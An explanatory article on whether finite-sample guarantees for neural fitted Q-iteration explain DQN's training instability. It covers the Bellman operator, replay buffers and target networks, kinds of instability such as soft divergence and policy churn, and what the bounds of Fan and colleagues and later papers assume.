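# Do finite-sample guarantees for neural fitted Q-iteration explain the instability of DQN?

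## Deep Q-networks, fitted Q-iteration and the kinds of instability

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring. The name also refers to the algorithm that trains the network. The algorithm is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. DeepMind introduced it in 2013 and revised it in 2015. The revised version learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games from screen pixels and the score, with the same network design and settings for every game.

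Theorists often study DQN through a simpler relative, neural fitted Q-iteration (neural FQI), which breaks learning into a series of ordinary regression problems. Neural FQI has finite-sample guarantees, which are upper bounds on how far the learned behaviour can fall short of the best possible, given the number of regressions and the amount of data in each. DQN itself is often unstable in training. Its estimates can exceed any reward possible in the game, its play can get worse after a period of doing well, and its results depend on a setting that neural FQI does not have.

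### The decision problem

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a finite list of actions, a probability distribution over next states for every state and action, and a numerical reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A single Atari frame is not a Markov state because it does not show which way a ball is moving, so DQN uses the last four frames as its state.

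A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the usual setting for Atari, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. If no single reward exceeds R_max in size, the discounted sum cannot exceed R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1−γ), the value ceiling V_max. The standard Atari setup clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 the ceiling is 100.

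The action value, or Q-value, of a state and action under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking that action and following the policy from then on. Q* is the set of action values under the best policy. The greedy policy for a Q-function takes the highest-valued action in each state. Following the greedy policy for Q* is optimal and requires no planning ahead.

The Bellman operator T turns any Q-function into a new one, in which an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

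(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)]

Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged. T also pulls any two functions closer together. Let the maximum norm ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞ be the largest gap between them over all states and actions. Then

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖∞ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖∞

This is because subtracting one update from the other cancels the rewards, leaving γ times the average difference between the two functions' maxima at the next states. Those maxima differ by no more than the largest gap between the functions, and averaging cannot increase that gap, so the largest gap after the update is at most γ times what it was before. Applying T repeatedly (value iteration) therefore converges to Q* from any starting guess, with an error after k rounds of at most γ^k times the original error. At γ = 0.99, this bound takes 69 rounds to halve and 230 to fall to a tenth.

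Nobody can run this procedure directly on Atari, because the transition probabilities are unknown and there are far too many states for a table. A neural network therefore has to estimate values for states absent from the data. Fitting the network to sampled transitions is a regression, which keeps errors small on average over its data, whereas the contraction applies to the largest error over all states and actions. Much of the theory of fitted Q-iteration is an attempt to connect these two kinds of error.

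### How DQN learns

The algorithm alternates between playing and learning:

1. Take the greedy action in the current state, or, with a small probability ε, a random one.
2. Store the transition (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′) in the replay buffer, overwriting the oldest entry when the buffer is full.
3. Draw a minibatch of stored transitions at random, typically 32.
4. For each of them compute a target, y = r + γ max_a′ Q_target(s′, a′), or just y = r if the game ended there. Q_target is the target network, a frozen earlier copy of the network in training.
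5. Take one gradient step that reduces (y − Q(s, a))², treating y as a constant.
6. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the target period, copy the current weights into the target network.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented a first version that lacked step 6 and computed y from the network being trained. It beat all earlier methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. They used the replay buffer to break a feedback loop. If the greedy action is to move left, most new data come from the left side of the screen, and if the estimates then change to favour moving right, most new data come from the right side. Sampling at random from a long record of past play smooths out those swings.

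The target network, added to DQN in 2015, addresses a feedback loop in the value estimates. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), an update that raises the value of one state and action often raises the values of the next state too, which raises the target. Computing the target from a frozen copy of the network delays this effect until the copy is next updated, which makes oscillation less likely. The textbook adds that the fundamental reasons for instability remain.

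DQN bootstraps, meaning that its targets use the current estimate for the next state. It is also off-policy, because it estimates the values of the greedy policy from data that older, partly random policies produced. Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation (here, the neural network) the deadly triad, because it can make value learning diverge.

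### Fitted Q-iteration

Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, gave fitted Q-iteration its name. Their method needs a set of recorded transitions, gathered in any way at all, and a regression algorithm. It starts from Q₀ = 0 everywhere. In each round it computes a target for every recorded transition i,

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ max_a′ Qₖ(s′ᵢ, a′)

and then fits a new function to those targets. With least squares the fit is

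Qₖ₊₁ = the function f in F that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(sᵢ, aᵢ))²

where F is the function class, meaning every function that the regression method could return (for a neural network, every setting of its weights). The first round estimates the immediate reward, and the Nth approximates the best return over N steps. Each target is noisy, since the next state is a matter of chance, but its average for a given state and action is exactly (TQₖ)(s, a). A good least-squares fit therefore comes close to TQₖ, and one round of regression approximates one application of the Bellman operator.

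The approximation can break the contraction. Ernst and colleagues proved that the sequence converges when the regression method predicts a weighted average of its training targets and the weights stay the same across iterations, as in nearest-neighbour methods. They had no such proof for regression methods in general. In their 2005 experiments, ensembles of "extremely randomised" decision trees, which lacked the guarantee, consistently outperformed ensembles of "totally randomised" trees, which had it, so the guarantee was a poor guide to performance.

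Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, used a neural network for the regression. He had found that adjusting the weights for one state and action unpredictably changed the values of others, and he thought this was the main reason online training of Q-networks was slow and unreliable. He therefore retrained the network on all stored transitions together, in repeated passes, until it had learned the current targets. On a simulated pole-balancing task, using a network with two hidden layers of five units each, 200 random episodes of about six steps gave a fully successful controller in all 50 repetitions of the experiment, and 50 episodes did so in 23. For a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, Riedmiller added transitions from the current greedy policy to the data set as training went on, which brings the method closer to DQN.

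### From one algorithm to the other

DQN and neural FQI compute the same target. They differ in what happens between one target and the next, and Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, get from DQN to neural FQI by idealising that interval. They first replace the replay buffer with independent draws from a fixed distribution σ over states and actions, on the grounds that a buffer of a million transitions from exploratory play comes close to this. The expected loss of a network with weights θ then splits in two:

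E[loss(θ)] = ‖Q_θ − TQ_target‖²_σ + variance of the targets

The first term is the mean squared distance, under σ, between the network and the exact Bellman update. While the target network is frozen, the variance term does not depend on θ, so minimising the loss amounts to fitting TQ_target. Without a frozen copy, the variance would change with θ, and the minimiser could be far from the intended function. Fan and colleagues then assume that the target period is long enough, and the optimiser good enough, for the gradient steps to reach the global minimum. Copying the weights at that point is exactly the step from Qₖ to Qₖ₊₁. They acknowledge that this assumption sets aside the non-convexity of neural network training.

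For Q-functions that are linear in fixed features, *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) shows that a target period of m updates equals m gradient steps on a regression with the target frozen. The target moves after every step when m = 1, and each period comes closer to a completed regression as m grows. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes each period as an inexact Bellman update when a table stores every value.

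The Atari experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrate how inexact each regression is. The agents made one gradient step every 16 frames and copied the target network every 10,000 frames, or every 625 steps. At 32 transitions a step, one "regression" drew 20,000 samples from a buffer that could hold a million. It therefore covered at most a fiftieth of a full buffer, whereas Riedmiller's network made several complete passes through its data for each new set of targets. However, each fit starts from the previous fit's weights, so it inherits earlier progress along with earlier mistakes.

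| | Neural FQI as Fan and colleagues analyse it | DQN as van Hasselt and colleagues ran it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data for each fit | Fresh independent transitions from one fixed distribution | Minibatches from a buffer that the agent's own changing policy fills |
| Optimisation | Exact minimum over the whole function class | 625 gradient steps from the previous weights |
| Possible outputs | Between −V_max and V_max, by definition of the class | Any number |
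| Policy in use during training | None; the greedy policy appears after the last round | The current greedy policy, with 1% random actions |

### Five kinds of instability

People who call DQN unstable may mean any of at least five different problems, and a guarantee may be relevant to one but not another.

Unbounded divergence means the value estimates grow without limit. It is the classical danger of the deadly triad, and textbook examples of it need only a couple of states. In a program, it ends in numerical overflow. Van Hasselt and colleagues looked for overflow in their Atari runs and found none.

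They did find soft divergence, their term for estimates beyond the value ceiling, whether or not the estimates later come back down. This failure is easy to detect. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, the ceiling is 100, so an estimate of 101 must be wrong even if the true value is unknown. But attainable returns are usually far below 100, so an estimate of 60 can be badly wrong and still pass this test.

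Overestimation means that the estimates are systematically higher than the true values, by any amount. One source is the maximum in the target. Suppose four actions are all worth 0 and the network estimates their values as 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. The errors average to zero, but the target uses the maximum, which is 1. Overestimation need not hurt the policy, because adding 10 to the value of every action doesn't change the greedy action. In some of van Hasselt and colleagues' runs, the agent played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000.

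A policy can also collapse between updates, sometimes while the value estimates stay at a normal size. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), a guide to reproducing the algorithm, warns that an agent averaging over 400 points in the game Breakout may average only about 200 after another long stretch of training. It attributes this partly to the fact that DQN learns values and derives its policy from them. Suppose the true values of two actions are 2 and 3. A network that estimates them at 0 and 1 picks the better action, although both estimates are wrong. If further training moves the estimates to 2 and 1, they are more accurate overall, but the network now picks the worse action.

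Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single gradient step changed the greedy action in roughly 10% of states in a typical DQN run on Atari. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of DQN, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions.

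This kind of churn is different from collapse. In many games, Schaul and colleagues' agents still learned well without any random actions, because the churn provided enough exploration. Performance often collapsed when the researchers removed both the random actions and the churn from the acting policy. They hypothesize that churn may partly explain an earlier finding that a good policy deteriorated while training on data from a frozen copy of itself.

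Their control experiments bear more directly on fitted Q-iteration. They trained agents normally for 50 million frames and then changed one thing at a time. Churn stayed about as high when they fixed the data distribution, or when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with actual returns, which turns the problem into supervised regression. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function of fixed features. This is the problem Riedmiller described with neural networks, here in a network with 1.7 million weights. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines churn in the same way, as unexpected changes in a network's outputs for states outside the minibatch.

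Smaller networks can oscillate for another reason. In the toy problems of *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020), DQN with four hidden units performed well on every problem. With two hidden units, its estimates for the two actions in one problem became nearly equal, so the policy kept switching between them and the returns dropped.

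Only a comparison of runs can show sensitivity to the target period. The period varies widely across ordinary setups. In one of their agents, Schaul and colleagues copied the target network every 7,500 gradient steps (120,000 frames), while van Hasselt and colleagues copied it every 625 steps. Weissmann and colleagues call the period a critical hyperparameter, meaning a setting chosen before training. Neural FQI with exact minimisation has no such period, so no bound for that algorithm can contain one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still lists sensitivity to hyperparameters among the field's practical weaknesses, along with the lack of global convergence guarantees once values no longer fit in a table.

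### When a bound explains a failure

A finite-sample guarantee is an upper bound on the loss of the final policy. A small bound is sufficient for a good policy but not necessary, so a large bound does not imply failure. Ernst and colleagues quote an example for value iteration without approximation error, where the loss of the policy after N rounds is at most 2γ^N R_max/(1−γ)². For clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, that is 20,000 × 0.99^N. Since returns range from −100 to 100, no policy can lose more than 200, and the bound is uninformative for the first 458 rounds. The policy may well be optimal by round ten, when the bound is still far above 200.

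To claim that a bound explains one of DQN's failures, one has to show that a particular term in the bound, or a particular assumption behind it that DQN violates, causes the failure. The most direct way is to change that one factor, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the failure appears or goes away. The experiment with actual returns tested bootstrapping this way. Churn persisted without bootstrapping, so bootstrapping cannot be what drives it.

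A bound may allow a failure without explaining it. Once an assumption breaks, the theorem no longer applies, so it is consistent with both good and bad outcomes. A theorem can also exclude a failure by assumption. Fan and colleagues analyse only networks whose outputs stay within the value ceiling, so soft divergence cannot occur in their setting, however poor the data or the fit. Their theorem gives no reason to expect estimates above 100, or to think that DQN, whose outputs have no such limit, will avoid them.

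An assumption that DQN always breaks also can't explain why only some runs go badly, unless the violation differs in kind or degree between the good runs and the bad ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that DQN combines all three parts of the deadly triad and still learned to play many Atari games.

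## What the finite-sample bounds prove and what they assume

The main theorem of Fan and colleagues concerns K rounds of neural FQI with n fresh transitions in each round. It limits how much the final policy, the greedy policy for the last fitted network, can lose against the best policy. Write Q^π for the true action values of that final policy, and let μ be any distribution of states and actions from which someone wants to judge it. If rewards and transition probabilities change smoothly with the state, then

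average of |Q* − Q^π| under μ ≤ C · φγ/(1−γ)² · |A| · (log n)^c · n^(−β/(2β+r)) + 4γ^(K+1) R_max/(1−γ)²

Here |A| is the number of actions, r is the number of coordinates that describe a state, and β measures the smoothness of the functions that the regressions have to fit. φ is the concentrability, which grows as the data cover less of the reachable states and actions. C and c are unspecified constants. More data per round shrinks the first term, and more rounds shrink the second.

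The proof has two steps. The first, error propagation, shows that the final policy is good if every regression closely fits its Bellman update. The second uses regression theory to find how many samples a close fit needs.

### From one-step errors to policy loss

Let ε be the largest one-step error in any of the K rounds. Error propagation gives

average loss ≤ 2φγ/(1−γ)² · ε + 4γ^(K+1) R_max/(1−γ)²

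The factor 1/(1−γ) appears twice because errors accumulate over the rounds of fitting and again over the steps of the greedy policy. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every fitted network misses its Bellman update by 0.01. Each later application of T shrinks old errors by a factor of γ, so the latest error counts in full, the one before it 0.99 times, the one before that 0.99² times, and so on. The sum is 0.01/(1−γ) = 1, so after many rounds the values can be off by 1. If the network rates one action 1 too high and another 1 too low, the greedy policy can choose an action that is worse by 2. If it does this at every step, it can lose a discounted total of 2/(1−γ) = 200. Since Q^π takes the first action as given, the losses start one step later, which multiplies the total by γ and makes it 198.

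The first kind of accumulation is easy to produce. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that adding a constant to the true value function produces a Bellman error of only 1−γ times that constant. At γ = 0.99, estimates that are 100 too high everywhere differ from their own Bellman update by only 1. If every regression comes out 1 too high, the estimates therefore drift towards Q* + 100, which is above the value ceiling wherever the true value is positive. The bound can also be very loose, because a uniform shift leaves the greedy policy unchanged and so causes no loss, while the bound on that loss for ε = 1 is 19,800.

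The theorem simplifies by using the largest error over all rounds. In the proof, an error from 230 rounds ago has about a tenth of the weight of the latest one. A single bad fit can therefore spoil the next few policies, but its effect fades if the later fits are good. This is consistent with value estimates that spike and recover, but it gives no reason to expect the spike.

Fan and colleagues credit the error-propagation analysis to Munos and Szepesvári (2008), who proved a version for fitted value iteration, which estimates one value per state instead of one per state and action. Munos and Szepesvári also gave finite-sample bounds for large classes of regression functions. Fan and colleagues say these bounds do not carry over to networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) because the capacity of such networks is too large. Antos,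 Szepesvári and Munos (2008) analyzed an algorithm that reuses one recorded trajectory in every round, assuming the trajectory's dependence on its past fades quickly enough. Fan and colleagues' new contribution in 2020 was the analysis of the regression step for deep networks.

### The bound at γ = 0.99

With rewards clipped to [−1, 1] and γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies ε by 2γ/(1−γ)² = 19,800, even when φ = 1. Values lie between −100 and 100, so no policy can fall more than 200 short of the optimum. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 200/19,800, or about 0.01, and each of the K regressions must reach that accuracy.

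The second term equals 40,000 × 0.99^(K+1). It drops below 200 after 527 rounds and below 1 after 1,054. If DQN copied its target network every 10,000 frames, 527 rounds would take about 5.3 million frames, a small part of a normal Atari run. The number of rounds is therefore a minor obstacle compared with the one-step error.

Some of the multiplier comes from using one network for every time step. Jamieson's University of Washington lecture *Fitted Q-Iteration* also treats tasks that end after H steps, where the algorithm fits a separate function for each step, working backwards from the last. The loss is then at most 2√C times the sum of the H one-step errors, where C is a concentrability constant. For H = 100 and C = 1, this is 200 times the one-step error, compared with 19,800 times in the discounted case. Discounted FQI, like DQN, ends with a single function that contains the accumulated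 errors of all rounds, and the policy uses it at every step.

### Concentrability

Regression controls the average error over the training distribution σ. The final policy and the best policy may visit states and actions in proportions that differ from σ, and φ measures how much this mismatch can increase the error.

To define it, start from μ, follow any sequence of m policies, and take the distribution of the state and action reached after m steps. Divide its density at each point by the density of σ, square the ratio, average the squares under σ and take the square root. The largest result over all possible sequences of policies is κ(m). Then

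φ = (1−γ)² Σ m γ^(m−1) κ(m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights add up to 1, so φ is a weighted average of the κ(m). At γ = 0.99 the largest weight falls on m near 100, so φ depends most on how well the data cover the states that policies can reach about a hundred steps ahead.

If there is more than one action, φ is greater than 1 for every data set. In each state, the least common action accounts for at most 1/|A| of the data, and one of the policies in the definition always takes that action. Every κ(m) is therefore at least √|A|. With the four actions of Breakout, φ is at least 2, and the one-step error has to stay below 0.005. With all 18 Atari actions, φ is at least 4.2.

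DQN does not spread its data evenly over actions either. If an agent follows a fixed greedy policy but picks one of 18 actions at random 1% of the time, the least common action in a state makes up 1 in 1,800 of the choices there. κ(m) is then at least 42, and the multiplier rises to about 840,000. A real replay buffer covers the actions more evenly, because the greedy policy keeps changing and the buffer mixes data from many versions of it, but the agent's designer has no direct way to tell by how much.

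The condition is harder to satisfy in environments without randomness, because a policy can reach a chosen state-action pair with certainty. If N different pairs are reachable after exactly m steps, at least one of them makes up no more than 1/N of the data, so κ(m) is at least √N. If every choice between two buttons in a game led to a screen that no other sequence of choices could reach, N would double with each step, and no data distribution could keep φ finite. In real games, many sequences of choices lead to the same screen, so N grows more slowly.

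The requirement covers all policies, including absurd ones. Jamieson explains that covering the best policy isn't enough, because the proof also depends on the states and actions that the learned policy visits, and nobody knows that policy in advance. His condition is simpler than φ, since it only requires that no policy visit any state-action pair more than C times as often as the pair appears in the data.

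### How much data a small one-step error takes

Each round is a regression whose true function is the Bellman update TQ_k. For this regression, Fan and colleagues prove that

(one-step error)² ≤ 4ω + C · (V_max²/n) · log N

where N now stands for the number of functions needed to come within 1/n of every network in the class, so log N measures the size of the class. The term ω is the worst-case squared distance between the Bellman update of some network in the class and the nearest network in the class. A larger class makes ω smaller and log N larger. The proof picks the network size that balances the two, which means that the number of nonzero weights has to grow with n, roughly as n^(r/(2β+r)).

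The balance gives a one-step error of order n^(−β/(2β+r)). In CartPole, a standard toy task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the state has four coordinates (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed at which it tips), so r = 4. If β = 1, which roughly means the function has no jumps and a limited slope, the exponent is −1/6, and halving the error takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much data. Reducing the error from 1 to 0.01, where the bound becomes informative, takes 100⁶, or a trillion, times as much.

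An Atari state is usually four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and with r = 28,224 the exponent is practically zero. Fan and colleagues therefore state their theorem more generally, for functions built by applying simpler functions one after another, each depending on only a few inputs. The exponent then depends on the component that is hardest to estimate. In the best case they describe, a sum of functions of one coordinate each, β = 1 gives an exponent of −1/3, so halving the error takes eight times the data however many coordinates there are. They motivate this structure by the way deep networks extract features in layers, but they don't tie it to any particular game.

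They also point out that no method can beat the rate n^(−β/(2β+r)) for smooth functions in general. This optimality result applies only to the regression problem and not to the multiplier in front, so it is no evidence that a policy learned with a one-step error of 0.1 or 1 would be bad.

### What the proof assumes

Apart from bounded rewards, a finite set of actions and states in a bounded region, the theorem rests on the following conditions.

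| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
| --- | --- |
| Fresh, independent transitions in every round | Makes the noise in the new data independent of the network that supplies the targets |
| The same sampling distribution σ in every round | Lets one number, φ, describe the coverage of the whole run |
| Finite concentrability | Turns average error under σ into policy loss |
| Smooth Bellman updates for every network in the class | Keeps ω small |
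| An exact global minimum in every regression | Removes the optimiser from the analysis |
| Network outputs between −V_max and V_max | Limits the size of the targets and their noise |
| Sparse ReLU networks whose size depends on n | Balances ω against log N |

DQN breaks several of these assumptions on every run. In the Atari setup that copies the target network every 10,000 frames, at most 10,000 new transitions enter a million-transition buffer between copies. At least 99% of a full buffer therefore stays the same from one round to the next, and the network that supplies the targets has already trained on much of it. Fan and colleagues use fresh samples to simplify the analysis, and they expect the method of Antos and colleagues would extend it to a fixed data set.

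The assumption that Bellman updates are smooth is a form of Bellman completeness, which requires that the function class can represent, at least closely, the Bellman update of each of its members. Jamieson calls the quantity corresponding to ω the inherent Bellman error and describes it as a floor that remains however much data there is. Lower bounds suggest that some condition of this kind is hard to avoid. Fan and colleagues argue that the smoothness condition holds when the reward and the probability density of the next state are smooth in the current state, because averaging over many possible next states smooths the kinks in the network. Under their argument, the smoothness constant can grow by a factor of up to 1 + V_max, which is 101 for Atari settings.

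They also argue that the condition can hold without any randomness. Nothing then averages out the kinks, so the steepness of the Bellman update depends directly on the network and the game's dynamics. A ReLU network has a limited slope, but the limit can rise with width and depth, which both grow with n in the theorem while the smoothness constants stay fixed. The deterministic case therefore needs an extra argument that the fitted networks don't become steeper as the data grow. Games with sudden events, where one pixel decides whether the paddle hits the ball, also have jumps in the reward or the values.

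### Networks that cannot exceed the value ceiling

The condition on network outputs matters most for instability. Fan and colleagues restrict their function class to networks whose outputs never exceed V_max in absolute value, because Q* and the action values of every policy stay within that limit. An ordinary network fitted to data won't necessarily stay within it.

In their setting, every network comes from a class whose outputs lie between −100 and 100, so soft divergence cannot occur in any round. The targets stay in the same range, because they lie between −1 − 0.99 × 100 = −100 and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

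Error propagation needs this limit only for the starting network, so it can also be applied to soft divergence. For Atari agents with estimates around 1,000, the largest possible target is 1 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 991. For the largest estimate to stay at 1,000, the network has to overshoot its target there by at least 9 in every round. Soft divergence therefore comes from one-step errors that are large somewhere, possibly in states that the data rarely contain. An error of 9 across the data would put the bound at 178,200, which would allow divergence without predicting it and would also allow a perfectly good policy.

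The ceiling is easy to impose in practice by clipping the network's output. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, does this for deep V-learning, a relative of DQN that learns one value per state and uses a model of the environment to choose actions. His proof shows that clipping never moves an estimate further from a target function that stays within the ceiling, so clipping does not worsen the error bound. Clipping makes soft divergence impossible because no estimate can exceed the ceiling. But the network can still estimate 60 for a state worth 5, and the policy can still collapse.

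### Samples that depend on one another

Of Fan and colleagues' assumptions, later work has examined independence most directly. *Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the assumption that dependence fades over time, using a measure called τ-mixing. The coefficient τ(k) measures how far knowing the history up to some moment moves the distribution of an observation k steps later away from its overall distribution. It is zero for independent data, and Halgryn and colleagues require it to shrink exponentially in k.

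The dependence between samples in a replay minibatch fades at least as fast as on the trajectory if the sampler keeps transitions in time order and never returns the same one twice. Two samples that are k places apart in the minibatch then come from moments at least k steps apart on the trajectory. Sampling without replacement meets these conditions if the samples are sorted by time afterwards, and so does drawing contiguous blocks. DQN's standard sampler draws with replacement and ignores order, so this result does not cover it.

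Their main theorem has the same shape as the earlier one, with the same second term, but the one-step error falls more slowly:

independent data: n^(−s/(2s+d))
exponentially fading dependence: n^(−s/(2s+2d))

Here s is the smoothness and d the dimension of the hardest component. With s = 1 and d = 4, the exponent goes from −1/6 to −1/10, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the data instead of 2⁶ = 64. With the exponent −1/10, reducing the error from 1 to 0.01 takes 10²⁰ times the data.

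The exponent changes because the bound from Halgryn and colleagues contains the square of log N, where the bound for independent data contains log N. This penalizes large networks more, so the best balance uses smaller ones. Halgryn and colleagues instead attribute the loss to neighbouring samples sharing some of their information, which makes n dependent samples equivalent to fewer independent ones. But in their proof, n dependent samples are equivalent to about n/log n independent ones, and that logarithmic factor cannot change the exponent. Since the result is an upper limit on the error, the gap between 64 and 1,024 may reflect the available proof technique more than any real difficulty of learning from trajectories.

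The theorem improves on its predecessor in other respects. It covers fully connected networks instead of sparse ones, and the dimension d can be that of the region where states lie, which may be much smaller than the number of coordinates. A game whose 28,224 pixels depend on a few moving objects could therefore count as low-dimensional.

Most of the other assumptions remain. The data must be stationary, meaning that one fixed policy generates them. Concentrability must be finite, the Bellman updates must be smooth, the fitted network must minimise the loss exactly, and the targets must not exceed the value ceiling. A new condition requires the noise in the targets to be independent of the state and action. This fails in any game that is predictable most of the time and random at certain moments, such as when a new ball appears. Halgryn and colleagues name stationarity as the main limitation,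 since the policy that fills a real replay buffer keeps changing, and they suggest that a weaker coverage condition might be enough.

The sample size n in their theorem is the size of the batch used to fit the network in one regression. DQN draws 32 transitions for each gradient step and never minimises the loss on them.

They also measured dependence in three standard tasks: CartPole, FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). For trajectories, they let trained agents play with a fixed greedy policy, then compared the distribution of later observations given a short stretch of history with the overall distribution. Observations a short time apart were clearly dependent in all three tasks. This dependence faded quickly in FrozenLake and LunarLander, consistent with the exponential assumption. It faded much more slowly in CartPole, where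 the assumption looks doubtful.

They made the same comparison for minibatches during DQN training. Sampling from the buffer reduced the dependence without removing it, and what remained fell roughly exponentially with the distance between samples in the batch, even in CartPole. These measurements used their block sampler, which deliberately returns neighbouring transitions. Two transitions that the standard sampler draws from a buffer of a million are usually hundreds of thousands of steps apart, and in a batch of 32, the chance that any two lie within 100 steps is about one in ten. So the measurements show that the independence assumption is false for trajectories and for this sampler, but they do not establish how much dependence there is in an ordinary DQN minibatch on Atari. They also do not test whether dependence is linked to instability, which would require varying the sampler and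 recording value spikes or collapses.

### Bounds that drop the exact minimiser

Three results try to do without exact minimisation. Each puts another strong condition in its place.

In a supplementary theorem, Fan and colleagues solve each regression with stochastic gradient descent on a very wide network with one hidden layer. They project the weights back into a ball around their initial values after every step, and restart each round from the same initial weights. The statistical part of the error falls as m^(−1/8), where m is proportional to the network's width, and the number of gradient steps must grow in proportion to m. Halving this part of the error therefore requires a network 256 times as wide and 256 times as many steps.

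The proof works because the weights of such a wide network barely change, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of fixed random features. Policy churn, an important source of DQN's instability, fell sharply on Atari when researchers replaced the deep network with a linear function of fixed features. The setting in which gradient descent provably solves the regression is therefore close to one in which churn is mostly absent. The theorem also assumes the weights are reset for each new target, whereas DQN carries them over.

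Another approach is to choose a network whose training problem has an equivalent convex form, so that gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. *On the Global Convergence of Fitted Q-Iteration with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2022) does this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A ReLU unit either passes its input through or outputs zero. If we fix in advance which data points switch on which units, the output is linear in the weights and the squared error is convex. There are usually too many on-off patterns to list, so the algorithm samples some at random and then runs projected gradient descent.

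The proof splits the one-step error into four parts, which come from the limits of the network, the finite sample, the unfinished optimisation and the patterns left out. The optimisation part shrinks as the number of gradient steps grows, so this bound accounts for stopping early, as does the supplementary theorem of Fan and colleagues. Bringing the loss within ε of a fixed floor takes on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples, so halving ε takes four times the data, whatever the dimension of the state.

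This fast rate comes with an error floor of 2φγ/(1−γ)² times the error from the network's limits and the missing patterns. At γ = 0.99 and φ = 1 the multiplier is again 19,800. Gaur and colleagues assume that for every function with values between 0 and V_max, and for every distribution of states and actions, some network in the class has a mean squared error of at most ε_bias. Taken literally, this condition rules out a small ε_bias for any network of fixed size. If a function jumps between 0 and 100 at random over far more points than the network has weights, the best network can do little better than predict 50 everywhere, so ε_bias is close to 2,500 and the floor is close to a million. The proof uses the condition only for Bellman updates of fitted networks, so a narrower assumption, again a form of completeness, would be enough. The result also needs finite concentrability and a simulator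 that returns a next state for any chosen state and action.

*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to analysing the algorithm people run. It covers gradient descent with momentum, a target network, and data from the current ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy one otherwise. The sampling distribution may therefore change from one target period to the next, but the analysis still treats the minibatches as independent draws from the buffer. It also assumes exact realisability, meaning that some setting W* of the weights reproduces Q*.

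Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance between the current weights and W* shrinks by a constant factor in each target period, until it reaches an error floor that falls as 1/√N, where N is the size of the buffer. This holds only if training starts close enough to W*. The permitted distance is proportional to the size of W*, inversely proportional to the number of units in a layer, and dependent on how sharply the loss curves around W*. A reviewer objected that this condition is demanding. Zhang and colleagues replied that it concerns the optimisation, not the quality of the initial policy, and that no weaker assumption was available for networks with many local minima. DQN starts from random weights, to which the theorem does not apply. Near W*, the weights contract towards it, so runaway estimates cannot occur there.

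The theorem also predicts that more exploration allows a more distant starting point but slows convergence. At γ = 0.99 the slowdown is tiny. The shrinking factor is γ + c(1−γ), where the constant c sets the level of exploration and can be at most (1−γ)² = 0.0001, so the factor stays between 0.99 and 0.990001.

The error floor contains the factor |A|R_max/((1−γ)²√N), multiplied by the share of greedy actions that are wrong and by an unspecified constant. This factor is 60 for Pong, which has six actions, with R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and a buffer of a million transitions.

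Zhang and colleagues tested their predictions on Pong with Double DQN, a variant that computes the maximum in its target differently. They varied the buffer size N between 400 and 2,500 transitions. The shortfall from a perfect score of 21 was almost proportional to 1/√N, and runs with larger buffers varied less. This matches the form of the theorem, but the buffers were hundreds of times smaller than the usual million, and a larger buffer could help for many other reasons, such as a more varied set of game situations. With no random actions, the agent improved fastest at first but ended up with the worst and least stable scores. This is evidence that exploration affects stability, at least in one game with a small buffer.

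### Whether the analysis justifies replay and target networks

Fan and colleagues claim that their analysis justifies experience replay and the target network, the two techniques that distinguish DQN from earlier Q-learning with neural networks. This claim is partly correct.

The argument for replay is that independent samples reduce the variance of the gradient and a broad distribution keeps φ small. But the analysis replaces the buffer with independent draws from σ, so it assumes the benefit it would have to demonstrate. No term in the bound depends on the buffer's size, the age of its contents or how fast the policy changes. The theorem shows that a buffer that supplied independent samples from a broad distribution would be useful, but not whether DQN's buffer does this.

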